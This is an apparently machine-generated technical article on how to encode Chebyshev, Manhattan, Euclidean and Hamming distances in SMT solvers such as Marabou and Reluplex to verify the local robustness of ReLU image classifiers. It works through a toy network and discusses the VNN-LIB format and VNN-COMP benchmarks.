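# Encoding distances other than Chebyshev in SMT solvers to verify neural network robustness

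## What the solver is asked, and where the distance enters

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Small changes to the input can alter that answer, even when a person would not notice them. Researchers call inputs changed in this way adversarial examples. Testing can find them but cannot show that there are none, because even a tiny region around an image contains infinitely many inputs. Formal verification tries to determine by proof whether such a region contains any adversarial examples.

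A neural network is locally robust at a given input if it assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of that input. One way to check this is to write the network and the property as a logical formula and pass the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers and truth values has a solution, and gives one if it does. The formula must define the distance. Most checks use the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest change made to any single feature (one number in the input). Other distances can suit a given problem better, but they are harder to put into a form that the solver can handle.

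### Joosse's attack detectors

*Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (Joosse, 2021), a master's thesis from Radboud University, studies attack detectors, which are programs that inspect each input to a classifier and flag the ones that look manipulated. Developers normally judge a detector on a test set of attacks made by some known method, which tells them little about how it would handle a new method. Joosse instead asked a solver whether there was another image, close to a given ordinary image, that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through.

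The classifier recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 units and ten output scores, and it classified 95.7 per cent of the test images correctly. Joosse first added random noise of up to 0.2 to every pixel, because the background of an MNIST image is exactly 0 and a detector could otherwise spot an attack just by checking whether the background pixels were still 0. He trained three kinds of detector (a linear one and two small neural networks) and attached each separately to the image, the hidden layer and the output scores, which made nine setups. The training attacks all came from the Fast Gradient Sign Method, with a step size of 0.1.

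Joosse chose Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, and ran it on 200 test images. "Close" meant a Chebyshev distance of at most 0.002, which takes two bounds per pixel, one 0.002 below the old value and one 0.002 above it. He explained that the Chebyshev distance was straightforward to encode, that larger radii quickly lengthened the runs, and that 0.002 was already enough to find what he was looking for. No query took longer than a minute.

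Some of the detectors were excellent by the usual measure, performance on a test set, which here held 9,540 attacked images and as many normal ones. Of the two neural-network detectors that read the image directly, the smaller missed 33 attacks and the larger missed 2, and neither raised a false alarm. Yet for both detectors, Marabou found an input within 0.002 of each of the 200 images that the classifier got wrong and the detector failed to flag. Across all nine setups, the fewer attacks a detector missed on the test set, the more images tended to have an undetected adversarial input nearby (a correlation of −0.804). A linear detector with a test accuracy of only 70 per cent had the best result on the solver's measure, 116 images out of 200.

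Joosse's explanation is that the detectors had overfitted to the one attack technique in their training data, which is probably part of the reason. But the training attacks also used a step fifty times the radius of the search, so the detectors had never had to recognise a change as small as 0.002 from any technique. The result also shows a weakness in the classifier, since an undetected adversarial input is also a misclassified one. At 95.7 per cent accuracy, the network would be expected to misclassify eight or nine of the 200 images before any change. The remaining 190 or so all had a misclassified input inside the tiny region that Marabou searched.

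For future work, Joosse suggested trying to encode other definitions of distance in an SMT solver. Earlier in the thesis, he named the Manhattan and Euclidean distances as ways to make "close" precise, but he did not pursue them.

### The query and its negation

Write c for the given input, r for the radius, and f_k(x) for the score of class k at input x. Let y be the class that the network assigns to c. The set of all inputs within distance r of c is the ball around c, whatever its shape; for the Chebyshev distance it is a box, a set with a lower and an upper bound on each feature. Local robustness is a claim about every x in the ball: f_y(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k. An SMT solver looks for a single solution, so the user submits the opposite claim:

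*Is there an x in the ball around c such that f_k(x) ≥ f_y(x) for some class k other than y?*

If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such x exists and the network is robust at c. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns such an x as a counterexample.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the same query from the implication that if x lies in the ball and the network computes these scores from x, then class y scores higher than every other class. An implication holds for all values of its variables exactly when its negation has no solution. The negation keeps the "if" part and denies the "then" part, so the solver receives three groups of constraints joined by "and": x is in the ball, the scores are what the network computes from x, and some other class scores at least as high as y.

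With "≥", a tie counts as a counterexample, whereas Joosse used strict inequalities, which exclude ties. Local robustness is defined here relative to the class that the network gives to c, even if that class is wrong, so a network can be perfectly robust around an image that it misclassifies. Joosse compared with the true label instead, so images that the classifier already got wrong could count among his 200.

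When the classes are the ten digits, "some other class" is an "or" of nine cases. Joosse made nine copies of each query for undetected adversarial inputs, one for each wrong class. A solution to any copy is a counterexample, and all nine must be unsatisfiable to prove that none exists.

### Turning the network into constraints

Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed once training is over. That is already a linear equation, and it goes into the formula unchanged. The unit then applies an activation function. For the networks considered here this is the ReLU, a = max(0, z), which passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU is not linear, but it is linear on each side of zero, so an "or" captures it exactly:

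(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z < 0 and a = 0)

The result is a formula in linear real arithmetic, the class of formulas that combine linear equations and inequalities over real numbers using "and", "or" and "not". The textbook shows that the encoding represents the network's behaviour exactly. A solver that always finishes with a correct answer on such formulas is therefore a complete verifier, meaning it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, given enough time.

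The Chebyshev ball can also be written in linear arithmetic. Linear arithmetic has no absolute value, but |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ r is equivalent to xᵢ − cᵢ ≤ r and cᵢ − xᵢ ≤ r together. For Joosse's classifier, the encoding has 858 variables (one for each input and output, and two for each hidden unit), 42 linear equations, 32 ReLUs and 1,568 bounds on pixels. The detector adds its own equations and ReLUs.

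### Four distances

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for the four distances that matter most in this field. Applied to an input x and a centre c, they are:

- Chebyshev distance (L∞): maxᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ|, the largest change made to any single feature.
- Manhattan distance (L1): Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes over all features.
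- Euclidean distance (L2): √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − cᵢ)²), the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- Hamming distance (L0): the number of features i with xᵢ ≠ cᵢ, whatever the size of each change.

A radius is meaningful only if the distance is specified. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.002, the new image lies at a corner of Joosse's box. Its Chebyshev distance from the original is 0.002, its Euclidean distance 0.056, its Manhattan distance 1.568 and its Hamming distance 784. If instead a single pixel goes from black to white, all four distances are 1. The single-pixel change is therefore 500 times larger than the first change under the Chebyshev distance, but smaller under the Manhattan distance.

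### A network with two inputs

A toy classifier makes the differences easy to compute by hand, and later sections use it again. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two classes. Class A always scores 1, and class B scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The centre is (0, 0), where B scores 0 and the network predicts A. The class can change once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, since B then ties with A.

The distance to the nearest such point depends on how it is measured. Under the Chebyshev distance, each input can move by up to r, so their sum can reach 2r and the least distance is 0.5. Under the Euclidean distance, the sum grows fastest along the diagonal, where it reaches r√2, so the least distance is 1/√2. Under the Manhattan distance, the sum cannot exceed r, so the least distance is 1, however the two inputs share the change. The least Hamming distance is one feature, but that feature has to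 move all the way to the end of its range. If the inputs could only go up to 0.9, the least Hamming distance would be two features, and the other three distances would stay the same.

| Distance | Nearest points where the class can change | Least distance | Query at radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | satisfiable |
| Euclidean | (0.5, 0.5) | about 0.707 | unsatisfiable |
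| Manhattan | every point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 | unsatisfiable |
| Hamming | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 feature | unsatisfiable |

At radius 0.6 the same network at the same centre is thus robust under three of the distances and not under the Chebyshev distance. (A Hamming radius of 0.6 permits no change at all, since one cannot change six tenths of a feature.)

The gap widens with the number of inputs. If B scored the ReLU of a sum of 784 inputs, the smallest Chebyshev distance would fall to 1/784, or about 0.0013, and the smallest Euclidean distance to 1/28, or about 0.036, while the Manhattan distance would stay at 1. Joosse's network is not a plain sum, but the arithmetic suggests that a change of 0.002 per pixel can be enough because several hundred negligible changes push the same score in the same direction.

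### How Reluplex searches

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, the procedure that *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced for networks with ReLUs. The obstacle was the "or" in each ReLU. A general SMT solver handles it with a case split, dividing the problem into one half where the ReLU is active (z at or above zero) and another where it is inactive. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than four billion for the 32 units in Joosse's classifier.

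Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable. The current values satisfy the equations at every step, but some may temporarily fall outside their bounds, and simplex repairs these violations one at a time. If an equation defines the variable to be repaired in terms of others, simplex first rewrites the equation so that it defines one of those others instead, a step called a pivot. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and also lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

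The toy network shows the method at work. Take the Chebyshev query at radius 0.6. The inputs x₁ and x₂ have bounds −0.6 and 0.6, z stands for the sum before the ReLU, and a for the value after it. The output constraint is a ≥ 1. To express z = x₁ + x₂, the method introduces a helper variable s = z − x₁ − x₂ and gives it the bounds 0 and 0. All variables start at 0. One possible run goes like this:

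1. The value of a lies below its lower bound. Reluplex raises a to 1.
2. Now the ReLU pair disagrees, since z = 0 should give a = 0. Reluplex raises z to 1, and s rises to 1 with it.
3. The helper s is out of bounds. A pivot rewrites the equation as x₁ = z − x₂ − s, and setting s back to 0 pushes x₁ up to 1.
4. Now x₁ is too large. A second pivot gives x₂ = z − x₁ − s. Lowering x₁ to 0.6 brings x₂ to 0.4.

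Every variable is now within its bounds and the ReLU constraint holds, so the query is satisfiable, with the counterexample (0.6, 0.4). Reluplex needed no case split here. In general, it splits on a ReLU only after repairing its pair of variables repeatedly. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs, a number they found by trial.

At radius 0.4, the solver can finish the proof by bound tightening alone, which means computing ranges for the network's internal values. Both inputs are at most 0.4, so z is at most 0.8, a is at most 0.8, and the constraint a ≥ 1 cannot hold. More often, bound tightening shows that some ReLU is active, or inactive, over the whole region, so the solver can treat it as a linear function and skip the split. Katz and colleagues often found in their experiments that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed all the others as active or inactive.

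Those experiments used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. On eight simple satisfiable queries with a four-hour limit, the general SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. For local robustness, again with the Chebyshev distance, Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one network at five radii. Around one point the network was robust up to 0.025, and Reluplex found counterexamples at 0.05 and above. Around another it was robust at every radius tried, but proving this took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. Repeating the query with a larger or smaller radius, as in a binary search, narrows down the smallest distance at which the class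 changes.

Katz and colleagues proved that the underlying problem, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of any such procedure probably grows exponentially with the size of the network. Their program also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which they acknowledged does not guarantee correct answers. Rounding errors are more worrying when the solver claims that no counterexample exists, because anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the class. Marabou can now produce a proof certificate for an unsatisfiable result, which a separate checker goes through step by step, although Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) note in *Marabou 2.0* that this mode works with only some of the tool's features. They also report that DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default procedure. DeepSoI measures the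 total amount by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce it to zero. The tool still uses case splits and bound tightening.

### Bounds and shared budgets

Of the three groups of constraints, only the one on the inputs involves the distance. The equations for the weighted sums, the ReLU pairs and the comparison of scores are the same for every distance.

The Chebyshev distance constrains each input feature with one lower and one upper bound. Simplex already keeps bounds for every variable, so the Chebyshev ball adds no equations. Marabou stores bounds separately from other linear constraints and starts its bound tightening from them. It uses the input ranges to compute a range for each unit in the first layer, then continues layer by layer through the network.

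Under the other three distances, how much one feature can change depends on the changes to the others. In the toy network with a Manhattan radius of 1, x₁ and x₂ can each reach 1, but when x₁ is 1, x₂ must be 0. Separate bounds cannot express this. The tightest box around that ball allows both inputs to be 1 at once, where B scores 2. An exact query therefore needs a constraint that involves several features at once. Linear inequalities are enough for the Manhattan distance, but the Euclidean distance requires squares and the Hamming distance requires counting the features that have changed. Marabou's programming interface accepts any linear constraint alongside the bounds, but only certain kinds of nonlinear ones, so whether a user can add the constraint without changing the solver depends on the distance.

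## The case for keeping the Chebyshev distance

A user who cares about the Euclidean or Manhattan distance may not need to encode it. The Chebyshev ball is a box that contains the Euclidean and Manhattan balls of the same radius, so a proof of robustness over the box covers them too. The box is also the easiest region for a solver to handle, and most of the field's shared formats and benchmarks assume it.

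### What a box saves the solver

Besides adding no variables or equations to those of the network, a box makes the first step of bound tightening exact. Let z be the weighted sum that a unit in the first hidden layer computes, and z₀ its value at the centre. Inside a box of radius r, each input can move to whichever end of its range raises z, regardless of what the other inputs do. So z ranges from

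z₀ − r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) to z₀ + r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

and some input in the box reaches each end.

This exactness is lost when the distance limits the total change across features. In the toy network of the previous section, class B ties with class A once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. Under a Manhattan radius of 0.6, the sum cannot exceed 0.6. But either input alone can reach 0.6, so bound tightening that starts from separate input ranges gives an upper bound of 1.2 and cannot rule out a tie. The solver then needs simplex to finish the proof. This takes almost no time with two inputs, but in a large network, a loose range in the first layer loosens later ranges and leaves more ReLUs to split on.

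A box can also be split into two smaller boxes by halving the range of one feature, and a tool can treat each half just like the original, whereas half of a Euclidean or Manhattan ball is not a ball. Example code from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, splits a region repeatedly in this way and by default analyses 8,192 boxes at a time. Each feature can also have its own pair of bounds without extra work, for example when one input is an age and another an income.

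A box query also gives the user a wide choice of solvers. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers and used only the Chebyshev distance, partly because many verifiers support it off the shelf. On 2,500 queries about MNIST networks with ReLUs, at radius 0.012, the five CPU-based verifiers solved 1,913 between them, but only 42 were solved by all five. One weak verifier could account for that low number by itself, but König also found that the best verifiers tend to solve different queries. A user whose box query times out can therefore reasonably try another verifier, which may not be possible with an unusual distance because only one verifier may accept the query.

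### What VNN-LIB can express

Many verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a text format that states the constraints and leaves the network in a separate file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from version 1.0, with a lower and an upper bound for each input followed by one comparison between two outputs.

Published accounts differ on what else version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 could not express. The accounts probably differ because version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so each developer wrote a parser that accepted a slightly different language. In practice, users could write only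 what their chosen tool could read, and bounds were the safe option.

Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), does have a grammar. Constraints may use addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or". That is enough for the Euclidean distance, because (x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)² ≤ r² uses only these operations. The Manhattan distance is harder to encode because the grammar has no absolute value. Every variable must also belong to a declared network, so there is no direct place for the helper variables that would normally replace the absolute values. A user could write one inequality for each combination of plus and minus signs, but that means four inequalities for two features and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. For the Hamming distance, the grammar can compare a feature with its original value but cannot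 count how many features differ.

A query may obey the grammar and still have no solver that supports it. The standard defines "logics", named subsets of the language that a solver may support, and a command for solvers to report their capabilities. Roy and colleagues explain that developers can therefore adopt version 2.0 without supporting nonlinear arithmetic. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects the reports so users can search for solvers by the class of arithmetic they need. Bounds on inputs are still the only constraints that users can expect practically any verifier to accept.

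Users can give any of these formulas directly to general SMT solvers such as Z3, which do not depend on VNN-LIB. But Z3 solved none of the eight simple queries on which Katz and colleagues compared it with Reluplex, so this option may be of little use except on small networks.

### The regions used in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers since 2020, reflects the same preference. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes the permitted properties as ranging from "adversarial robustness over multiple hyper-boxes" (boxes with any number of dimensions) to safety constraints. The 2025 and 2026 reports repeat the sentence.

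Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe each benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The benchmark for vision transformers, a kind of image classifier, uses a Chebyshev radius of 1/255 on small colour images. The one for traffic signs uses Chebyshev radii from 1 to 15, presumably on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For safeNLP, a benchmark on sentences, the proposers turned each sentence and altered versions with the same meaning into 30 numbers each, then took the smallest box around the results. That box comes from examples of permitted changes rather than from a radius.

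Some benchmark proposers built conditions into the network when bounds could not express them. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes logical puzzles whose inputs must be exactly 0 or 1. Its input region is still the box from 0 to 1, but a second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the query requires this output to be at most 0. In LinearizeNN, the condition on the outputs depended on the inputs, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer.

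The same trick would work for a distance. A few extra ReLUs per feature can compute the Manhattan distance from the centre as one more output, which the query can then bound. But the verified network is no longer the deployed one. Roy and colleagues raise the same objection to merging several networks into one before verification.

In LSNC-ReLU, a competition benchmark on the stability of a controller for a small drone, the region is a ring rather than a box. It contains the states where a trained function V takes values between two limits.

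In 2026 the organisers accepted version 2.0 of the format for the first time. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, so none of them depended on the new features. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Developers handled most of the version 2.0 files and used version 1.0 when their tool did not support a construct. They entered five of the thirteen tools in every benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year. The format is therefore a weaker reason to keep the box than it was in 2025, although permitting other regions does not make solvers fast on them.

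### One proof for three distances

The relation between the balls is pure geometry and will hold whatever happens to the tools. Write dᵢ = xᵢ − cᵢ for the change to feature i. For every input x,

maxᵢ |dᵢ| ≤ √(Σᵢ dᵢ²) ≤ Σᵢ |dᵢ|.

The Euclidean distance is at least the Chebyshev distance because the sum of the squared coordinate differences dᵢ² includes the largest square. It is at most the Manhattan distance because squaring Σᵢ |dᵢ| gives all the squares dᵢ² plus products of the form 2|dᵢ||dⱼ|, none of which is negative. For the same centre and radius, the Manhattan ball therefore lies inside the Euclidean ball, which lies inside the Chebyshev box. If the solver finds no counterexample in the box, there is none in the other two balls, so one query verifies robustness at that radius for all three distances.

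A Euclidean or Manhattan ball that contains the box needs a larger radius than the box. Inside a box of radius r, every |dᵢ| is at most r, so the Manhattan distance from the centre is at most nr. The sum of the n squares is at most nr², so the Euclidean distance is at most r√n. The corners of the box reach both limits. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a corner is 28r from the centre in Euclidean distance and 784r in Manhattan distance. For the small colour images of the transformer benchmark, which have 3,072 values, the Euclidean distance is about 55r.

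These factors show when a box query settles the matter for another distance:

| Distance wanted, with radius R | A proof is enough if the box has radius | Any counterexample counts if the box has radius | The second box radius for 784 pixels and R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | R | R/√n | about 0.036 |
| Manhattan | R | R/n | about 0.0013 |

A counterexample from a box between these two sizes needs checking, which is easy to do by computing its distance from the centre. If that distance is at most R, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because there could be another counterexample within R of the centre.

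The toy network at radius 0.6 shows the problem. The run of Reluplex in the previous section ended with the counterexample (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.72 from the centre in Euclidean distance and 1 in Manhattan distance, outside both balls of radius 0.6. The counterexamples fill a small triangle in one corner of the box, entirely outside both balls, so the network is robust at this radius under both distances, but the box query cannot show it. Box proofs work here only for radii below 0.5, while the true limits are about 0.707 for the Euclidean distance and 1 for the Manhattan distance.

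With two features, losing a factor of √2 for the Euclidean distance and 2 for the Manhattan distance is the worst that can happen. How much a box loses in general depends on how the network spreads its weights. Suppose that class B scored the ReLU of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and that the class changed when the sum reached some positive value t. If the features have enough room to move, the least distances from a centre at zero are:

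- Chebyshev: t / Σᵢ |wᵢ|
- Euclidean: t / √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)
- Manhattan: t / maxᵢ |wᵢ|

If a linear function has only one nonzero weight, its output can change by the same amount within Chebyshev, Euclidean and Manhattan balls of equal radius, so replacing either of the other balls with the Chebyshev box doesn't loosen the bound. If all n weights have the same size, the box overestimates the largest change by a factor of √n for the Euclidean ball and n for the Manhattan ball. Image classifiers combine small contributions from hundreds of pixels, so they are probably closer to the second case.

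A box also contains much more space to search. With n features, a Manhattan ball fills only 1/n! of the box with the same radius, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. That is half of the box for two features, but less than a three-millionth for ten. Other linear constraints can enclose the ball more tightly, as a later section explains. It still makes sense to try the box first, because it takes one standard query, and if the answer is "unsatisfiable", the user has the proof without encoding anything new.

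### Few features, changed a lot

The Hamming distance does not fit this nesting. Turning one pixel from black to white is the smallest possible change under the Hamming distance but the largest possible under the Chebyshev distance. A single box that allows this change in any pixel must let every pixel take every value, so it contains every possible image. A classifier is robust on that box only if it gives all images the same class. For any useful classifier, the solver will find a counterexample, and the user will learn nothing about changes to one pixel.

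The toy network shows this too if its inputs are limited to values from −0.9 to 0.9. It is then robust at a Hamming radius of 1, since neither input alone can bring the sum to 1. But the smallest box that contains every one-feature change is the whole square, including the corner (0.9, 0.9), where class B scores 1.8 and wins.

However, a box can let particular features vary and hold the rest fixed. In a VNN-COMP benchmark for VGG16, a large image classifier, the proposer randomly chose which pixels could change, and the number ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. A proof for one chosen pixel does not cover a change to any other, so the user needs a separate box for every possible choice. An MNIST image requires 784 boxes if any one pixel may change, 306,936 if any two may, and about 80 million if any three may. VNN-LIB can join boxes with "or", but the list is manageable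 only for one pixel and is far too long for three.

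## The case for exact linear encodings: Manhattan, weighted and transport distances

A query over a Chebyshev box can leave robustness under the Manhattan distance undecided, because its counterexamples may lie outside the Manhattan ball. Linear real arithmetic can encode the Manhattan ball exactly, using one extra variable per feature, so a complete verifier with enough time will always reach a definite answer. Similar encodings exist for weighted distances, a family of distances between Chebyshev and Manhattan, and a transport distance that measures how far brightness moves across an image.

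### Balls with flat faces

A linear inequality such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 cuts space along a flat surface and keeps one side. Joining several inequalities with "and" defines a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and "or" combines polyhedra into a union. Linear real arithmetic cannot define any other shape. Helper variables do not change this, because projecting a polyhedron onto fewer dimensions gives another polyhedron. A distance therefore has an exact linear encoding when its ball is a finite union of polyhedra.

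With two features and a centre at (0, 0), the Manhattan ball is a square standing on one corner. Four inequalities define it:

x₁ + x₂ ≤ r, x₁ − x₂ ≤ r, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ r, −x₁ − x₂ ≤ r

The Euclidean ball is curved, so no finite number of flat faces can reproduce it exactly. The Hamming ball is a union of flat pieces, but there are usually so many that it needs a different approach, described in the next section.

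The Chebyshev, Manhattan and Euclidean distances are all p-metrics, which add up the p-th powers of the sizes of the changes and take the p-th root (the Chebyshev distance is the limit for large p). Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that only the Manhattan and Chebyshev distances in this family lead to linear constraints. He proves that local robustness of a ReLU network is in co-NP for both, which means that every failure of robustness has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The certificate records which side of zero each ReLU's input lies on and which comparison of scores fails, rather than the counterexample itself, whose coordinates might need too many digits. Given this record, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can decide in polynomial time whether they have a solution. Switching from the Chebyshev to the Manhattan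 distance therefore keeps the query in the same worst-case complexity class, although actual running times may differ a great deal.

Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation under linear constraints with some variables limited to whole numbers, have the same requirement. The verifier in Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) accepts any union of polyhedra as the input region. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the approach as complete when the input region and the network are linear or piecewise linear.

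### Absolute values as ReLUs

Listing the faces of the Manhattan ball one by one takes 2ⁿ inequalities for n features. A solver for ReLU networks offers a way around this, because it already handles functions that bend at zero:

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

The absolute value of a number z equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), where at least one of the two terms is always 0. To encode the Manhattan ball of radius r around c, the user applies this identity to each change xᵢ − cᵢ and requires the total to be at most r, which takes two ReLUs per feature.

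Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, needed only one. They wrote the maximum of two numbers as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Since |z| is the larger of z and −z, it follows that

|z| = ReLU(2z) − z.

For z = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for z = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. With this formula, Reluplex can use the Manhattan distance without changes to its code. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) also states that Reluplex can be extended to the Manhattan distance, but that the method does not generalise easily to other p-metrics.

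The drawback is that each added ReLU may require a case split, and an MNIST image adds 784 of them. Many should not need one. Where the original pixel is 0, as in the background of a digit, the change cannot be negative, so bound tightening fixes the ReLU as active. This works only if the query also constrains pixels to lie between 0 and 1. Pixels that start strictly between 0 and 1 can change in either direction, so the solver may have to split on their ReLUs.

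### One helper variable per feature

The Manhattan ball also has an encoding that needs no ReLUs. It introduces a helper variable tᵢ for each feature and requires

tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ and tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ for every i,

t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ r.

This adds n variables and 2n + 1 inequalities, or 784 variables and 1,569 inequalities for an MNIST image. The encoding contains no "or", so the distance adds no case splits. Tjeng and colleagues use the same helper variables in their verifier, but they minimise the sum to find the nearest adversarial example instead of comparing it with a fixed radius. They note that the encoding adds no integer variables, which play the role of case splits in mixed-integer programming.

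To prove the encoding exact, one has to show that an input x is in the ball if and only if some values of tᵢ satisfy the inequalities. Suppose first that x is in the ball. Setting each tᵢ to |xᵢ − cᵢ| satisfies all of them. Now suppose that some values of tᵢ satisfy them. Each tᵢ is at least xᵢ − cᵢ and at least cᵢ − xᵢ, so it is at least |xᵢ − cᵢ|. Therefore

Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ Σᵢ tᵢ ≤ r,

and x is in the ball.

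The helper variables can be larger than the absolute values. With a centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 1, a solver could return x = (0.3, 0.2) with t = (0.6, 0.4), which overstates a distance of 0.5 as 1. The encoding is still correct, because if the overstated total is within the radius, the true distance is too. But to find how far away a counterexample is, a user should calculate the distance using x, not t.

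In the toy network at a Manhattan radius of 0.6, the solver can add t₁ ≥ x₁ and t₂ ≥ x₂ to get x₁ + x₂ ≤ t₁ + t₂ ≤ 0.6. The score of class B is then at most 0.6 and cannot reach 1, so the solver proves the query unsatisfiable without a case split.

VNN-LIB does not support helper variables such as tᵢ, but a change of variables avoids the need for them. Each feature becomes xᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ ≥ 0 is an increase and qᵢ ≥ 0 a decrease, and the sum of all pᵢ and qᵢ must be at most r. If both are positive for the same feature, the sum overstates the distance, which is again harmless. A network can take p and q as its inputs if its first layer uses each weight twice, once for pᵢ and once with the opposite sign for qᵢ. For pixels between 0 and 1, the limits pᵢ ≤ 1 − cᵢ and qᵢ ≤ cᵢ keep every image valid. An MNIST query then has 1,568 inputs with ordinary bounds and one extra inequality,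 which the grammar of version 2.0 allows. The verified network differs from the deployed one only in its first layer, and the conversion is simple enough to check by hand.

### Why the bound must come from above

The helper variables can be too large but never too small, so the encoding works only when the query sets an upper limit on the distance. Suppose a user wants inputs at least r away from the centre and writes t₁ + … + tₙ ≥ r. The solver can leave x at the centre and set t₁ to r. Every input satisfies the formula if t₁ is large enough, so the constraint doesn't exclude inputs closer than r.

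A lower bound on the distance from a centre needs an "or" between linear inequalities, so the solver needs case splits. Linear inequalities joined only by "and" define a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, even if the inequalities use helper variables. The set of points at least r from a centre is not convex, because the line between two points on directly opposite sides passes through the centre.

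Even the Chebyshev distance can involve binary variables when it is maximised. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) maximises the Chebyshev distance between two inputs in a box, as part of a check on whether a network is invertible there. The encoding uses two binary variables per feature and requires exactly one variable across all features to equal 1. That variable identifies the feature with the largest difference and the sign of the difference.

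Ordinary local robustness avoids the problem because its distance appears in the "if" part of the claim, which stays the same when the claim is negated. Wurm defines a property that also has a distance in the "then" part, where every input within ε of the centre must give outputs within δ of the original outputs. The solver then has to look for outputs more than δ away, which is a lower bound on the output distance. With ten output scores, the Chebyshev version is an "or" of 20 comparisons, and the Manhattan version can use ten absolute values written as ReLUs. This adds little compared with one ReLU for each of 784 pixels, and the input distance can keep its helper variables.

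### Carlini and Katz's 360 searches

Carlini and colleagues tested the ReLU encoding soon after the release of Reluplex. They wanted to find the smallest distance from an image to an adversarial example, and prove that it was the smallest. They could then measure how close existing attacks come to the optimum and check whether a proposed defence really moves adversarial examples further away.

They trained a small network on MNIST digits. It had three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97 per cent. They also trained a version with adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples and trains the network to classify them correctly. For each of ten test images, they looked for the nearest image that the network would assign to each of the nine other digits. That made 90 targeted searches for each combination of network and distance, and 360 in total.

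Each search began with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for a small change that gives the desired class. The example's distance from the original image was the initial upper limit, and the lower limit was 0. Reluplex then narrowed the range by binary search. A counterexample within the tested radius lowered the upper limit, and a proof that none existed raised the lower limit. The search finished when the limits were less than 0.001 apart, but many searches timed out first.

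| Network | Distance | Searches finished, out of 90 | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean least distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Chebyshev | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Plain | Manhattan | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 |
| Adversarially trained | Chebyshev | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained | Manhattan | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

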